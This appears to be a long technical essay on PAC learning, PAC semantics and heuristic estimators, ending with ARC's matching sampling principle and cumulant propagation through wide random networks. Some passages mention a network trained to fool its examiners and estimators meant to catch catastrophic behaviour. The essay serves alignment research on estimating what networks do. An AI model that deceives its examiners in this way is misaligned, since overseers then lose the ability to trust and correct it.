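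A simple version of the system can do this by keeping a sample of situations and answering yes to a question if the statement is true in all of them. Suppose each situation has 20 yes/no properties, and each question is whether every situation meets at least one of three conditions, such as "it flies, or it swims, or it has no feathers". There are 9,120 such questions. The argument for finite classes applies with questions in place of rules, and gives 20 × (ln 9,120 + 3.00), or 243 examples. With 95% confidence, every statement that gets a yes is then true in at least 95% of situations. The system never has to find the unknown formula that determines which situations turn up in the sample.

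This works so easily because the sample shows all 20 properties of every situation. Real observations leave some properties out. A visitor who sees a bird on the ground doesn't know whether it can fly. Khardon and Roth (1999), in *Learning to Reason with a Restricted View*, extended their approach to partial observations, but found a trade-off among what the system could learn, how much help it needed and which questions it could answer.

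Juba's solution brings back logical proof. Suppose we know that the birds in an aviary fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time, we see that most of the birds don't eat the fish. We can infer that most of them fly, although we haven't seen any of them fly and nobody has told us which are penguins.

For each bird, the algorithm fills in what we observed and checks whether the known rules then prove that the bird flies. If we saw the bird refuse fish, the rules imply that it isn't a penguin and therefore flies, so the proof succeeds. If we didn't see whether it ate fish, the proof fails. The algorithm then reports the share of birds for which it found a proof.

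Juba and Chakraborty (2015), in *Lecture 19*, give the number of observations needed as

m = (1/2γ²) ln(2/δ),

where γ is the margin of error. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, m is 738. If the algorithm finds a proof for 90% of 738 birds, we can be 95% confident that at least 85% of the aviary's birds fly, provided that the known rules are right.

Facts can be hidden for any reason. For example, fish-eating birds might feed only when nobody is looking. A bird whose diet we missed counts as a failure, so hidden facts can make the estimate too low but never too high. The birds themselves must still be a random sample from the aviary.

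The second half of the theorem concerns unwritten knowledge. Suppose some extra facts or rules would complete a proof, and we can see that they all hold at once in at least a fraction p + γ of the observations. Then, with high probability, the algorithm reports at least p. In the aviary, the extra fact is "it doesn't eat fish", which the algorithm uses without stating it or searching for it.

This is easier than explicit learning in two ways. An agnostic learner has to find the rule with the fewest exceptions, and Juba notes that doing this efficiently even for conjunctions would also solve the problem of learning formulas like Khardon and Roth's. The implicit method has no such search, only 738 attempts at a proof. Unlike an agnostic learner, it also needs no more data when there are more possible rules, because only one question is at stake. (Answering a thousand questions from the same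 sample would bring back the logarithm in the agnostic formula, but only of a thousand.)

Some of the imperfect rules that the method can use are very useful. For instance, planning programs usually rely on the rule that nothing changes unless an action changes it. This is never quite true, but it holds often enough to be useful for planning.

The method has to search for a restricted kind of proof, such as one that needs only a few intermediate results at a time, because finding proofs in general is intractable. A low score may only mean that no such proof exists or that too much was missing from the observations. The algorithm also doesn't write down any rules, so people can't read them, check them for mistakes or use them on another problem. They have to keep the examples and go back to them for each new question.

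### Tests on text and on noisy data

The theorem about chains has little practical use if learned rules are so inaccurate that a second step only adds noise. Loizos Michael and Valiant tested this in 2008 on half a million English sentences. The task was to predict a deleted word from the rest of its sentence, for 268 target words. Their baseline used learned rules about the words within a fixed distance of the gap and those words' parts of speech, an approach that had already worked well on many language tasks. They then learned additional rules from the same text, meant to capture common sense, and chaining these rules together gave a measurable improvement over the baseline.

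The result is good evidence that errors need not overwhelm a chain of learned rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules captured common sense, since a rule can help fill a gap just because certain words often occur together.

Later work mostly extended the implicit method. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, by Vaishak Belle and Juba, extended it from fixed lists of properties to statements about objects and their relations. *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (2020) extended it to numerical constraints and included the first implementation of the PAC-semantics framework. On linear programs, where the task is to find the best value that satisfies a set of constraints, the implicit method could be much faster than first learning the constraints explicitly, and it handled noise better.

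Valiant (2026) returns to the subject in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, where he argues that the principles of machine learning justify trusting language models to produce smooth prose, but that nothing comparable justifies trusting its content. He proposes a method of principled reasoning that he says is efficient enough to be practical. His complaint also applies to the deleted-word task, because a system can get very good at supplying the next word without any guarantee that the resulting claims are true.

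### What happens to the penguins

Suppose a birdwatcher sees 10,000 birds, of which 50 are penguins and the rest can fly. The rule "birds fly" is wrong about every penguin but holds for 99.5% of the birds. Its error rate of 0.5% is half of what ε = 0.01 allows, so the rule passes.

Chaining gives an even odder result. "Penguins are birds" is always true, and "birds fly" holds in 99.5% of cases, so "if it is a penguin, it flies" also holds in at least 99.5% of cases. This is possible because an if-then rule counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and 99.5% of the birds aren't penguins. "If it is a penguin, it doesn't fly" also holds, in 100% of cases. The two rules don't conflict in PAC semantics, because together they imply that the next bird won't be a penguin, which is true 99.5% of the time.

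If a group makes up a share p of all cases, a rule with error at most ε can be wrong about up to ε/p of the group. For penguins that is 0.01/0.005, or 200%, so the rule could be wrong about every penguin. The same is true of any group whose share is smaller than ε, including rare inputs on which an AI model fails.

The obvious fix is to judge a rule only on the cases it is about. Juba and Li already do this for birds, by testing "flies" on the distribution of birds instead of the distribution of everything. Otherwise, if only 0.8% of the animals someone notices are birds, "birds fly" and "birds never fly" both pass at ε = 0.01. If we do the same for penguins, "flies" always fails and "doesn't fly" always holds, so the birdwatcher gets the right answer.

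This requires more data, because we need 299 cases without an exception to be 95% confident that a rule fails at most 1% of the time. For a rule about birds, 299 birds are enough, but a rule about penguins requires 299 penguins. If one bird in 200 is a penguin, a birdwatcher who takes birds as they come will meet about 60,000 birds before seeing that many. For a species that makes up one bird in a million, the watcher would have to meet about 300 million. Going to a penguin colony would greatly reduce the number of birds needed, but only someone who already suspects that penguins are different would have a reason to go. A watcher who has met 300 birds has a 22% chance of never having seen a penguin.

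A stricter tolerance would limit how often a rule fails in every group of a given size, without anyone having to name the groups. If a rule fails in at most 0.005% of all cases, it fails in at most 1% of any group as common as penguins. Confirming this also takes about 60,000 birds, this time with no exceptions. "Birds fly unless they are penguins" might meet this standard if there were no chicks or birds with broken wings. As things are, hardly any commonsense rule would meet it, and PAC semantics was meant to make such rules usable.

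Conditioning each rule on its own group allows for some exceptions, but the theorem about chains requires all the rules to hold under one distribution. Suppose 99% of birds fly and 99% of flying animals are insects. Each rule is accurate on its own group, but chaining them implies that birds are insects, which is false of every bird. To chain safely, we would have to test both rules on birds, and the second fails for every bird that flies. A system that reasons about penguins would have to test every rule in the chain on penguins, and then again on any group of penguins that might be exceptional. Each narrower group leaves fewer examples to test with.

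Default logics handle Chilly much more easily, because somebody states that penguins don't fly. Juba's method can accept such statements too. In the aviary, the exception for penguins was part of the background knowledge, and watching the birds eat could not have revealed it. This seems the most sensible approach for rare exceptions, because one reliable sentence from a zookeeper can replace 60,000 observations. But the guarantee then depends on the zookeeper being right, which the observations at feeding time can't confirm.

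## Early success criteria for heuristic estimators

Juba's method lets people supply rules that observation alone would not reveal. A heuristic estimator depends entirely on such help, because it combines the arguments it receives into a best guess. Before ARC adopted sampling as its benchmark, researchers had proposed two different standards for these guesses. One was coherence, which requires the guesses to be consistent with one another and with anything that has been proved. The other was optimality, which requires that no efficient algorithm make noticeably smaller errors on average.

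### Multiply first, correct later

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they can't calculate exactly. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, wanted to turn this practice into an algorithm. They thought much of the practice relies on one rule, which Terence Tao had stated in 2012. If we know the probabilities of two events but not how they are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate the probability that both happen, and we revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

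Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so if we presume that the primality of x and x + 2 is independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for all x up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

The estimate needs correcting for obvious connections between x and x + 2. If x is odd, so is x + 2, so both are odd half the time rather than a quarter, which doubles the estimate. Two independent numbers would both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both do so only a third of the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it gets closer to 1 for larger primes. Together the corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, giving 8,250 pairs, compared with the true number of 8,169.

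The same rule fails for x and x + 1. It predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that these probabilities account only for chance in how the primes fall, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. They do not require the estimates to be calibrated, so some statements with an estimated probability of 1 may be false.

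Such a connection can be hard to see. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions, but the rule predicts about three among numbers up to a million, and infinitely many in all. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, so if there are no small solutions there can't be any large ones. The rule did better on a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, where it predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there are none, but Noam Elkies disproved this in 1988. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481.

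### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that an estimator should have, and left the last two informal.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a number that is already written out is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
| Respect for proofs | A proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever the other arguments are. |
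| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing. |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X does not change the estimate of X. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. |

These properties exclude some simple methods, such as always returning the midpoint of the range that people have proved for a quantity. Suppose people have proved only that A and B are each 0 or 1. This method then estimates each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2. But the products themselves add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal 0.

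Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every argument to improve the estimate. In ARC's example of estimating the sum of twenty digits, the true sum is 78 and the first guess is 90. The first calculation is correct, yet it raises the guess to 90.5, further from the true sum. Someone could also mislead the estimator by revealing only the high digits.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and finding one was their first open problem. Another was to formalise as many convincing arguments as possible without accepting spurious ones. They proposed to collect arguments that mathematicians find convincing, and the answer each one leads to. An estimator would have to reach the same answers and stay close to them even when it was also given misleading arguments. Since an estimator could pass by memorising the answers, they planned to keep some examples private, as machine-learning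 researchers do with test data. But the test measures agreement with convincing arguments, and these can be wrong, as the one about cubes was.

A third open problem was to estimate how often a logical circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. The paper's best attempt was a forerunner of the cumulant propagation later used on neural networks, and it often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

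Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed a further principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. In its simplest form the principle is

G(Y − G(Y|π) | π) = 0.

Here G(Y|π) is the estimate of Y given the argument π, and Y − G(Y|π) is its error. Given the same argument, G should estimate this error as zero. For example, if G estimated 90 for the digits and then estimated that this was 3 too low, its first estimate should have been 93.

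One stronger form, *iterated estimation*, concerns arguments that G has not yet taken into account. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it, then

G(G(Y|Π) | Π′) = G(Y|Π′).

Before G receives the calculation for 101, its estimate of its next guess should be 90. The next guess will be 90.5, but G's inputs so far give no reason to predict a rise rather than a fall.

The other strong form, *error orthogonality*, also rules out errors that G could predict from its estimates of other quantities. For any quantities X and Y, and any parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

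G((Y − G(Y|Π)) · G(X|Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

If G's estimates of the total tended to be too low whenever its estimate of the first digit was high, G could improve them by adding a multiple of the first digit's estimate. The condition applies only when G has already used the arguments in Π₁ to estimate Y. An estimate of 90 made without any calculations tends to be too low when the first digit turns out to be 9.

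Christiano and colleagues report two difficulties with these forms. A designer could satisfy iterated estimation simply by programming G to recognise questions about its own estimates and return the required answer. The conditions are also hard to use in a search for G, because even the simplest involves G's own code. They don't determine what G should return for an ordinary sum.

### Coherent but inaccurate

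The six properties also don't make G accurate. Consider an estimator that treats every digit it hasn't been shown as a 9. Its first guess for the sum of the twenty digits is 180, and the calculation for 101 lowers this to 176. As long as the arguments only reveal individual digits, its estimates of sums and products of those digits have all six properties. It also never predicts an error, because it treats the remaining digits as certain to be 9s. But its first guess is too high by 102. If digits are spread evenly from 0 to 9, its mean squared error is 28.5 per digit, compared with 8.25 for a guess of 4.5.

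Coherence relates the guesses to one another, so a bad starting point can spread consistently through all of them.

More serious attempts have also produced unsatisfactory estimators. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explores two criteria, linearity and respect for proofs, in the setting of circuits. An algorithm can meet both by treating them as constraints and solving for estimates that satisfy them. But according to Christiano and colleagues, uninformative arguments can change this algorithm's estimates.

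They then tried to bring in the true values. They chose a distribution of problems and required the error to be uncorrelated with certain predictors X, in the sense that

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where f(Y) is the estimate and E is the average over the distribution. They call this *accuracy* with respect to X, but it doesn't limit the size of the errors. Suppose Y is 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimator that returns 3c₂ has errors that average to zero and are uncorrelated with its own estimates. So does one that always returns 0, although its mean squared error is 13 instead of 4.

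Adding more predictors makes the condition stricter but harder to meet. The permanent of a square grid of numbers illustrates the problem. To calculate it, we multiply one number from each row and column, in every possible way, and add the products. For a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Exact calculation is infeasible for large grids, but there are simple estimates:

- Multiplying the row averages, 1.5 and 3.5, and doubling because there are two products, gives 10.5.
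- The column averages, 2 and 3, give 12.
- The average of the whole grid, 2.5, used twice, gives 12.5.

A natural way to combine them is to multiply the first two and divide by the third, which gives 10.08, but this method isn't accurate in the required sense. A weighted sum fitted by regression is accurate in that sense, but it gives negative estimates for some grids with no negative numbers, even though the permanent of such a grid can't be negative.

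Another problem was to estimate the average product of many correlated normal variables. Christiano and colleagues proved that even finding the right weights for two estimates can be as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. They also thought the choice of distribution was arbitrary. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and they had no formal version of the principle that satisfied them.

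### The best that an efficient algorithm can do

An older proposal starts from the size of the errors. Suppose a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of ten to one that the number isn't prime. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, use this bet to motivate their definition. About one number in 16 of this size is prime. A quick check rules out division by 2, 3 and 5, which raises the chance to nearly one in four, so the bet is worth taking. (It loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

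The number was never random, and with more time we could have worked out the answer. Kosoy and Appel therefore judge a guess against what other algorithms could achieve with similar resources. Let f(x) be the correct answer to a question x, and let D_k be a distribution over questions for each size k. An efficient algorithm P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every efficient algorithm Q,

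E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

The averages are over questions from D_k, and "efficient" means running in time polynomial in k. In the basic version, ε(k) must shrink faster than every power of 1/k. The criterion uses squared error because reporting honest probabilities minimizes it on average. For example, if an algorithm can't tell certain questions apart and the answer to a quarter of them is yes, its best estimate for each is 1/4.

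Eve, the eavesdropper, tries to tell whether an RSA-encrypted number was originally odd. If RSA is secure, she fails as a PAC learner, but she can be an optimal estimator by answering 1/2 every time. Her mean squared error is then 1/4, and no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better. Kosoy and Appel prove this for a general class of such unpredictable bits.

The parts of the definition correspond roughly to those of agnostic PAC learning.

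| Agnostic PAC learning | Optimal estimation |
|---|---|
| Labels known only through examples | A function f with a fixed definition, usually too slow to compute |
| Any distribution D | One given distribution for each size k |
| The best rule in the class H | The best efficient algorithm |
| Error within ε of the best | Mean squared error within ε(k) of the best |
| Failure with probability at most δ | No counterpart, since unlucky coin tosses count towards the average error |
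| A limit on the number of examples | A limit on running time |

An optimal estimator thus has to succeed on only one problem, but against every efficient algorithm.

Kosoy and Appel also give a nearly equivalent definition, in which an opponent sees the question and the estimate and tries to predict the direction of the error. The estimator passes if the average of (P(x) − f(x)) · S is negligible for every bounded quantity S that the opponent can compute efficiently. This is almost the same equation as the 2024 accuracy condition, but it must hold for every efficient predictor. This condition is strong enough to limit the size of the errors, because anyone who found an S that predicted them could improve the estimator by subtracting a small multiple of S from its estimates.

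Many coherence properties then follow as theorems. If two estimators pass this test, their sum passes it for the sum of the two quantities. The same holds for products under a formal independence condition. Optimal estimators are also calibrated under certain conditions, so among questions with estimates between 20% and 30%, the share whose answer is yes is close to that range.

### When an optimal estimator exists

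Some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose that for each size k, all questions of that size have the same answer, yes or no, but no efficient algorithm can work out which. An optimal estimator would have to match the accuracy of both an algorithm that always answers yes and one that always answers no. Since one of these is correct at each size, the estimator would be almost exactly right at every large size, which we assumed to be impossible.

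Kosoy and Appel proved that every problem has an optimal estimator under a relaxed definition, which adds a separate time budget and requires the excess error to be small only in a certain average over budgets. The definition also allows *advice* in the complexity-theory sense, which is a short string that may depend on the size and the budget but is the same for every question of that size. It is not an explanation of one particular quantity, like π. The advice can therefore be the best short program for that size and budget, but finding this program may take a great deal of computation, or even be impossible for any algorithm.

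A second theorem avoids this for problems where an efficient algorithm can generate random questions along with answers that are right on average. Eve can generate such pairs by encrypting numbers herself. The estimator generates a sample, tries every short program on it, and uses the one with the smallest squared error. It needs no advice unless the sampler does. Kosoy and Appel note that this method is closely related to agnostic PAC learning, with short programs as the hypothesis class.

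The method is efficient only in theory. With a budget of about a million steps per run, it tests about two million programs of up to 20 bits on 800 questions, which can take nearly two quadrillion steps. The bound in the proof allows a squared error about 0.45 above that of the best of these programs. This is vacuous for yes/no questions, because always answering 1/2 gives an error of 0.25. More questions would tighten the bound, but the method would still have to test all two million programs.

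Where optimal estimators exist, they are essentially unique. Kosoy and Appel prove that any two that pass the opponent's test differ by a negligible amount on average, provided that very long questions are rare enough. For example, if one estimator always answered 20% and another 30%, answering 25% would have a squared error 0.0025 below the average of theirs, so they couldn't both be optimal. PAC learning has no such result, since two rules that are each wrong about 5% of mushrooms can disagree about 10% of them.

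With enough advice, an optimal estimator also remains optimal when an efficient algorithm changes the distribution by giving some questions more weight. The permitted excess error is larger if those questions are rarer in the original distribution, the same weakness that rules about birds had with penguins. But if their share of the original distribution stays fixed as k grows, the excess is still negligible for large k. The guarantee does not cover questions that never occur in the original distribution.

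### Explanations and single networks

A good heuristic estimator should change its estimate from 1/2 to the correct answer when given Alice's secret primes as an argument. Kosoy and Appel's definition does not include such arguments or require an estimator to respond to them. Under their definition, an estimator that always answers 1/2 is already optimal for Eve's problem.

If the explanation were part of the question, an optimal estimator would have to use it wherever doing so could help an efficient algorithm. But the estimator could still choose its method by track record, as the one that searches through short programs does, whereas ARC wants estimates that follow from a computation's structure. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2022 that sampling gives the same estimate for a program even if its code is scrambled beyond recognition, so the estimate can't show why the program behaves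 as it does.

Optimality is also a poor guide to any single network, because it limits errors only as k grows without bound. Changing an algorithm's answers at finitely many sizes doesn't affect whether it is optimal. An optimal estimator could therefore be badly wrong about every network that anyone will ever build.

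## The matching sampling principle and the case of wide random networks

In November 2025 ARC proposed the matching sampling principle, a standard that applies to individual networks, not just to problems of ever-growing size. An estimator must use reasoning from the network's structure to do at least as well as sampling does in the same time.

### The principle clause by clause

An architecture, M, is the fixed plan of a computation, such as the number and size of a network's layers. Its parameters, θ, are the weights. In ARC's statement the network M_θ receives two strings of random bits, a context c and an input x. The task is to estimate, for a given c, the average of M_θ(c, x) over all x. Slightly rephrased, ARC's principle is:

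> Every architecture M has an estimator G with the following property. For every θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:
>
> 1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
> 2. The squared error of G, averaged over random c, is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x, also averaged over c.
> 3. G is mechanistic.

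Apart from the constant multiple that the O in the first clause allows, the first two clauses describe exactly what sampling achieves. If ε is 0.01, sampling makes 1/ε² = 10,000 runs, and its mean squared error is the variance of one run divided by 10,000. For a network that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 1/4 and the typical error is 0.005. G must be at least as accurate in about the same time.

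The designer must choose G knowing only the architecture. Someone else may then pick the weights that are hardest for G. The explanation is chosen last, so it can depend on the weights, and finding it may take any amount of computation.

ARC limits the length of the explanation π for two reasons. It hopes to update π alongside the weights during training, which is feasible only if the two are of similar size. It also thinks an object containing much more structure than its size would be an "outrageous coincidence".

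The context c closes a loophole in ARC's first draft of the principle, which had no c. In that version, π could have stated the network's average output for G to copy. With a random context, π would have to state an average for each possible c. If c has 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ averages, and *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that such a table would exceed the length limit. An explanation of how the network works should help with every context. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over c because c could be the code of an arbitrary program, which G would have to understand without help, since π can't depend on c.

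This repair works only when there are many contexts. If an architecture has just a thousand contexts, a table of a thousand averages easily fits in π for a large network, and the first two clauses don't rule it out.

The principle also has a version without ε, which requires G to match the accuracy of a single run in the same time. Suppose a new computation runs the network on m inputs and returns the average. One run takes m times as long and has 1/m of the variance, so matching it amounts to matching m samples of the original network. (The two versions are not quite equivalent, because one estimator has to work for every m.) The new computation could also be a much better sampling algorithm, which G would then have to match too.

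*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) calls this general conjecture "bold". If it is true, we could reason about the rules of chess and the strengths of two networks' strategies to estimate how often one would beat the other, without having them play.

### Explanations that someone can find

A good explanation is only useful if someone can find it. Eve had enough examples to determine the secret key but still couldn't find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain".

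In this version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into the weights θ. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. G must then match sampling on average over both c and s. The original principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so that T can output the worst weights and E the most helpful explanation.

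Because E has the seed, it can follow training step by step and record structure as it forms. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) explains why this may be necessary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its input-output behaviour. If a network's weights ended up scrambled in this way, efficient analysis of the finished network would not reveal its structure, but someone who had watched the training might have noted that structure before it disappeared. If E takes as long as T, the total computation for training doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

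G does not have to check that π is true. Suppose T generates a great many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network is an extreme case with no special structure. E has access to the search and can report it, but cannot give a short proof that it happened, so G has to use the report without verifying it. ARC accepts this because the train-and-explain guarantee already covers the accuracy of estimates based on E's explanations. Verifying them would multiply G's running time by about the size of θ, which is infeasible for a network with billions of weights.

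The limit on E's time doesn't remove the problem that arises when there are few contexts. Training a large network involves an enormous number of runs, and E could use that many runs to sample the answers and write them into π.

There is little sign of a general method for E so far. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest trained model ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that ARC has not reached the same understanding of a model with 432 despite substantial effort. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator.

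### Side by side with PAC learning

Most parts of the principle have a counterpart in PAC learning.

| PAC learning | Matching sampling principle |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis class H | Architecture M |
| Any target rule f in H | Any parameters θ |
| Any distribution D, unknown to the learner | Uniformly random bits |
| Labelled examples of f | The parameters themselves, and π |
| Number of examples, m(ε, δ) | Running time, O(Time(M_θ)/ε²) |
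| Error at most ε, or within ε of the best rule in H | Squared error no greater than that of sampling |
| Success with probability at least 1 − δ over samples | Success on average over contexts |
| An efficient algorithm for finding a good rule | An efficient algorithm for finding π |

PAC learning and the matching sampling principle both require the designer to choose a method before learning which target it will face, and the method must cope with the worst target. Both also judge success against a benchmark. The principle compares the estimator with a rival method, sampling, and Schurz's meta-induction is likewise judged against rival methods. If sampling gives a poor estimate in the available time, the estimator can therefore meet the standard with an equally poor one.

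PAC learning has no counterpart to π. A PAC learner sees only f's values on some examples and gets no hints from anyone who knows f. G is given the complete description of the network and π, a hint from someone who may have unlimited computing power, so its only constraint is time.

The two also differ in what they assume about inputs. A PAC guarantee holds for every distribution, while the principle assumes random bits. Real networks receive photographs and questions, so ARC proposes putting a generator in front of the network, such as a program that turns random bits into pictures of animals, and treating the two as a single computation. An online critique, *Where did D go*, objects that this moves the gap between assumed and real inputs without closing it, because the generator becomes part of the parameters and nothing ensures that its outputs match the inputs the network will receive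 in use.

That seems right, and *A Mike's-Eye View* comes close to agreeing. We can't deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework, so we have to count. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because it thinks nothing has shaped them to fool the network's examiners, whereas training may have shaped the network to do so. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't answer Hume's question about tomorrow's inputs. Like PAC learning, ARC's approach still assumes that they will come from the same source as yesterday's.

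### What "mechanistic" excludes

Sampling satisfies the first two clauses for every architecture, even with π left blank. Without the third clause, the principle would be a textbook fact about averages. Everything new in the principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's work, describes it as "feels pretty different from sampling". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the definition was still informal in December 2026, when a counterexample had just disproved a stronger conjecture that might have replaced it.

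Informally, a mechanistic estimator calculates the average from the network's structure. ARC's usual rule is that the estimator must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. For example, if two neurons are active together on 100 random inputs, the estimator must not infer from this that they generally are.

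ARC illustrates the rule with a network that takes n bits as input. A simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and π contains nothing else of use. G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which for 30-bit inputs is about one in 11 million, because only 100 of the 2ⁿ outputs are known and there is no structural reason to revise the estimate of 0 for the others.

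Carnap rejected equal weighting of all possible states because it behaved in the same way. If the network always outputs 1, the estimate of 100/2ⁿ is wrong by almost the largest possible amount. ARC replies that a network that always outputs 1 must do so for a reason, that the reason has a short description, and that G would estimate 1 if π contained that description.

*A Mike's-Eye View* gives an example in which the same refusal helps. The task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Sampling scores m random numbers and divides the total by m. The mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the two signs are equally common and that one number's score is no guide to another's. It can score the same m numbers, but it divides their total by 2³⁰, so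 each score changes only that number's contribution to the average.

If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so an answer of zero is very accurate. Sampling would need about a billion draws to be as accurate. ARC did not prove that knowing one score doesn't help predict another, and noted only that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

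The example also shows that a mechanistic estimator may use randomness to choose which numbers to examine, as long as it draws no conclusion about the ones it leaves out.

Probability theory guarantees the accuracy of sampling, and nothing comparable supports a heuristic assumption about structure. ARC still forbids sampling because it gains nothing from structure, whereas an estimator that used the independence of the three conditions for the catastrophe flag needed far fewer runs. ARC hopes that an estimator that uses structure to at least match sampling on every network will greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this doesn't follow from the principle.

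### Why structure might be enough

Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that with 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a gap this large can't be an accident, so something about the circuit must explain it.

If several parts of the circuit use the same inputs, as in the small circuit where multiplying gave 1/16 instead of 1/8, π can include a description of the overlap. G can then correct its estimate without running the circuit.

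Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output. There are 1,024 ways to set them, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of these. The 49% has no further explanation, since a random set of 1,024 answers will often be that uneven. But π can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can then check each of the 1,024 cases.

If G has time to run only 512 of the 1,024 cases, it should count each of the rest as 1/2. For random answers, its mean squared error is then 1/8,192. Sampling with 512 runs has a mean squared error of 1/2,048, four times as large, partly because it repeats some cases. G's advantage is smallest at this halfway point. With no runs, its guess of 1/2 is as accurate as sampling with 1,024 runs, and after 1,024 runs G has the exact answer. ARC claims only that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling, not that it can always beat it by a wide margin,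 because ARC expects many computations to contain a core of unexplained detail like these 1,024 cases.

This is an argument for expecting the principle to be true, and it also gives ARC a reply if G does worse than sampling, which is that π left out part of the structure. The reply is fair, because the principle is only that a good explanation exists. But it means that a failed attempt is hardly ever evidence against the principle. Proofs for particular kinds of network are more informative.

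### Passing a distribution through a network

The main case ARC has proved concerns multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. Each layer has n units, where n is the width. Each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by its own weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. In ARC's experiments this function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After L such hidden layers, a final set of weighted sums gives n outputs.

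The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent standard normal variables. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and must estimate each output's average over all inputs. In the principle's terms, the weights are the context c, and θ and π are empty because a random network has no special structure to point out.

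Wu and colleagues solve this with cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and dependence among three variables at a time. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, without ever running the network on an input.

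A toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows the steps when we track only means, variances and covariances.

The first layer computes z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = x₁. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. These values are exact, since the cumulants of weighted sums follow from the cumulants of their terms.

The next step is ReLU. Replacing the negative half of a standard normal variable with zeros gives a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The algorithm approximates the covariance. ReLU passes on small changes half the time, so the algorithm multiplies the earlier covariance of 0.6 by 1/2 for each of the two units and gets 0.15. The exact value is 0.18.

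Suppose a unit in the second layer subtracts one of these results from the other. The difference has mean 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If we treat the difference as normal and apply ReLU again, the estimated mean of the output is 0.399 × √0.382, or about 0.247.

The true mean is 0.178, so the estimate is 38% too high. An average over 28 random inputs would typically be as accurate. Part of the error comes from the approximate covariance. The rest comes from treating the difference as normal, when it is exactly zero whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens more than a third of the time.

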